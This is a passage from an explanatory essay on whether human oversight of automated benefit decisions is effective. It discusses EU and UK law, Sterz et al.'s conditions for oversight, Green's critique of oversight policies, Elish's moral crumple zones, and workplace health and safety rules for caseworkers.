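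Under both the British and EU rules, a caseworker who approves an automated decision without really reviewing it can leave the claimant with less protection than if no one had been involved. Claimants have the right to human intervention only if the original decision was solely automated, so they lose it if the agency persuades a court that the caseworker's involvement was meaningful. They can still use ordinary benefit appeals.

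### What would make her oversight effective?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four conditions that are more demanding than the explicit wording of any of these laws. An overseer needs enough *causal power* to change the system's behavior or its effects, and *epistemic access*, the ability to understand the relevant parts of the situation. She also needs the *self-control* to act on what she has understood, and *fitting intentions*, such as wanting to prevent wrongful refusals.

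The caseworker formally has causal power, because she can change the result. Her epistemic access is poor if the screen shows a score without the facts behind it, or if she has no time to read them. Fatigue late in a shift can weaken her self-control. Her intentions may be the least obvious problem, because if the agency rewards her for clearing the queue, she may come to aim at that, even though she has the training and authority the AI Act requires.

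Sterz and colleagues' conditions would help an agency find out why oversight is failing, which an approval rate can't do. They are harder to use as a legal test because they come in degrees, and a court would have to decide how much understanding or self-control is enough. A court would also find it difficult to inspect intentions, though it could inspect targets and bonuses.

A law that only requires a human somewhere in the process is much easier to satisfy. Faas and colleagues suggest that even an interface that only lets people approve or ignore a recommendation might meet such a requirement. They also question whether the law should require a human at all when the safest design leaves that person nothing meaningful to contribute.

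### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people can't perform the oversight the policies call for. He argued that the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. That reassurance would be justified if people reliably caught the software's errors.

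Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. The caseworker's agency would have to test whether people in her position catch wrong scores before relying on them to do so. Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers to manage risks and test their systems, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require them to measure how many errors overseers catch.

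One reply is that a human check lets people appeal and get mistakes corrected, which improving the software's average accuracy would not do. If the software confuses a claimant with someone of the same name, she can explain this to a person, who can look at her documents and change the result.

This is a good argument for human review after a complaint, but a much weaker one for having a caseworker approve every score beforehand. The reviewer has one contested case, new information from the claimant and a reason to suspect a mistake, all of which the caseworker lacks. Reviewers can still defer to the system, so they need the power to reopen the whole case.

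An appeal by itself also corrects only one claimant's case. If 100 claimants are wrongly refused, ten appeal and eight win, 92 still don't get their money. People who are ill or don't know that software was involved may be the least likely to appeal. An agency that takes appeals seriously would use the eight successful ones to look for the same mistake in other files.

### The moral crumple zone

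Approving every score can also expose the caseworker to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* when, as the nearest human, she takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control, protecting the technical system and its makers.

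One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the system had signaled it to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly with confusing information, after years in which automation had done most of the flying.

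Operators are sometimes at fault, and the idea of a crumple zone shouldn't excuse all of them. A caseworker who has ten minutes per claim but approves each one without reading it so she can leave early deserves some of the blame. If she instead has to get through 600 claims a day, the person who set that target deserves much more of the blame than she does. Her name is on the approval in both cases, so an investigation that starts from the log will find her first. As the drone experiment showed, how responsible an operator feels is a separate matter.

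The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the caseworker. But Articles 14 and 26 don't stop her employer from disciplining her for a bad approval or for too many overrides. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further. It requires companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms to give the people who oversee their automated decisions the authority to override those decisions, and it bars the companies from dismissing or punishing overseers for doing this job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It wouldn't cover a benefits agency, but it shows that lawmakers can write such protection into law.

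### Health and safety law

The laws above mainly protect the people affected by decisions, but health and safety law protects the caseworker herself, and it applies now. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work requires employers to assess risks to workers' health in every aspect of their work and to adapt the work to the individual, particularly to alleviate "monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". Approving a score every six seconds to meet a quota could easily be both kinds of work.

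The directive also requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety. In that consultation, the caseworkers could discuss the daily target before the agency installs the software. A separate 1990 directive on display screen work requires employers to look for mental stress and systems to present information in a format and at a pace adapted to operators. Bainbridge had asked for something similar in 1983.

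Employers in Britain must also assess the risk of work-related stress. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, publishes standards for managing it that cover six areas, including the demands of the work and employees' control over it. Under the standard on control, employees should have a say in how they do their work and, where possible, in its pace. The standards are guidance, but the caseworker's union could use them to make specific requests.

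European employers' organisations and trade unions have also jointly committed to guaranteeing human control over machines and AI at work. This commitment is more ambitious than the directives, but a claimant or caseworker can't enforce it like a statute. Niehaus and colleagues connect the principle of human control with psychosocial risks, the risks to health from how an employer organises work.

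None of these health and safety rules gives the caseworker a right to override a score. An agency could meet its duty to reduce monotony by rotating her to other tasks or by automating the approvals entirely. It could also give her fewer claims and enough time to investigate them, which would help both her and the claimants, but a safety inspector concerned only with her health would have no reason to prefer this to the other options.
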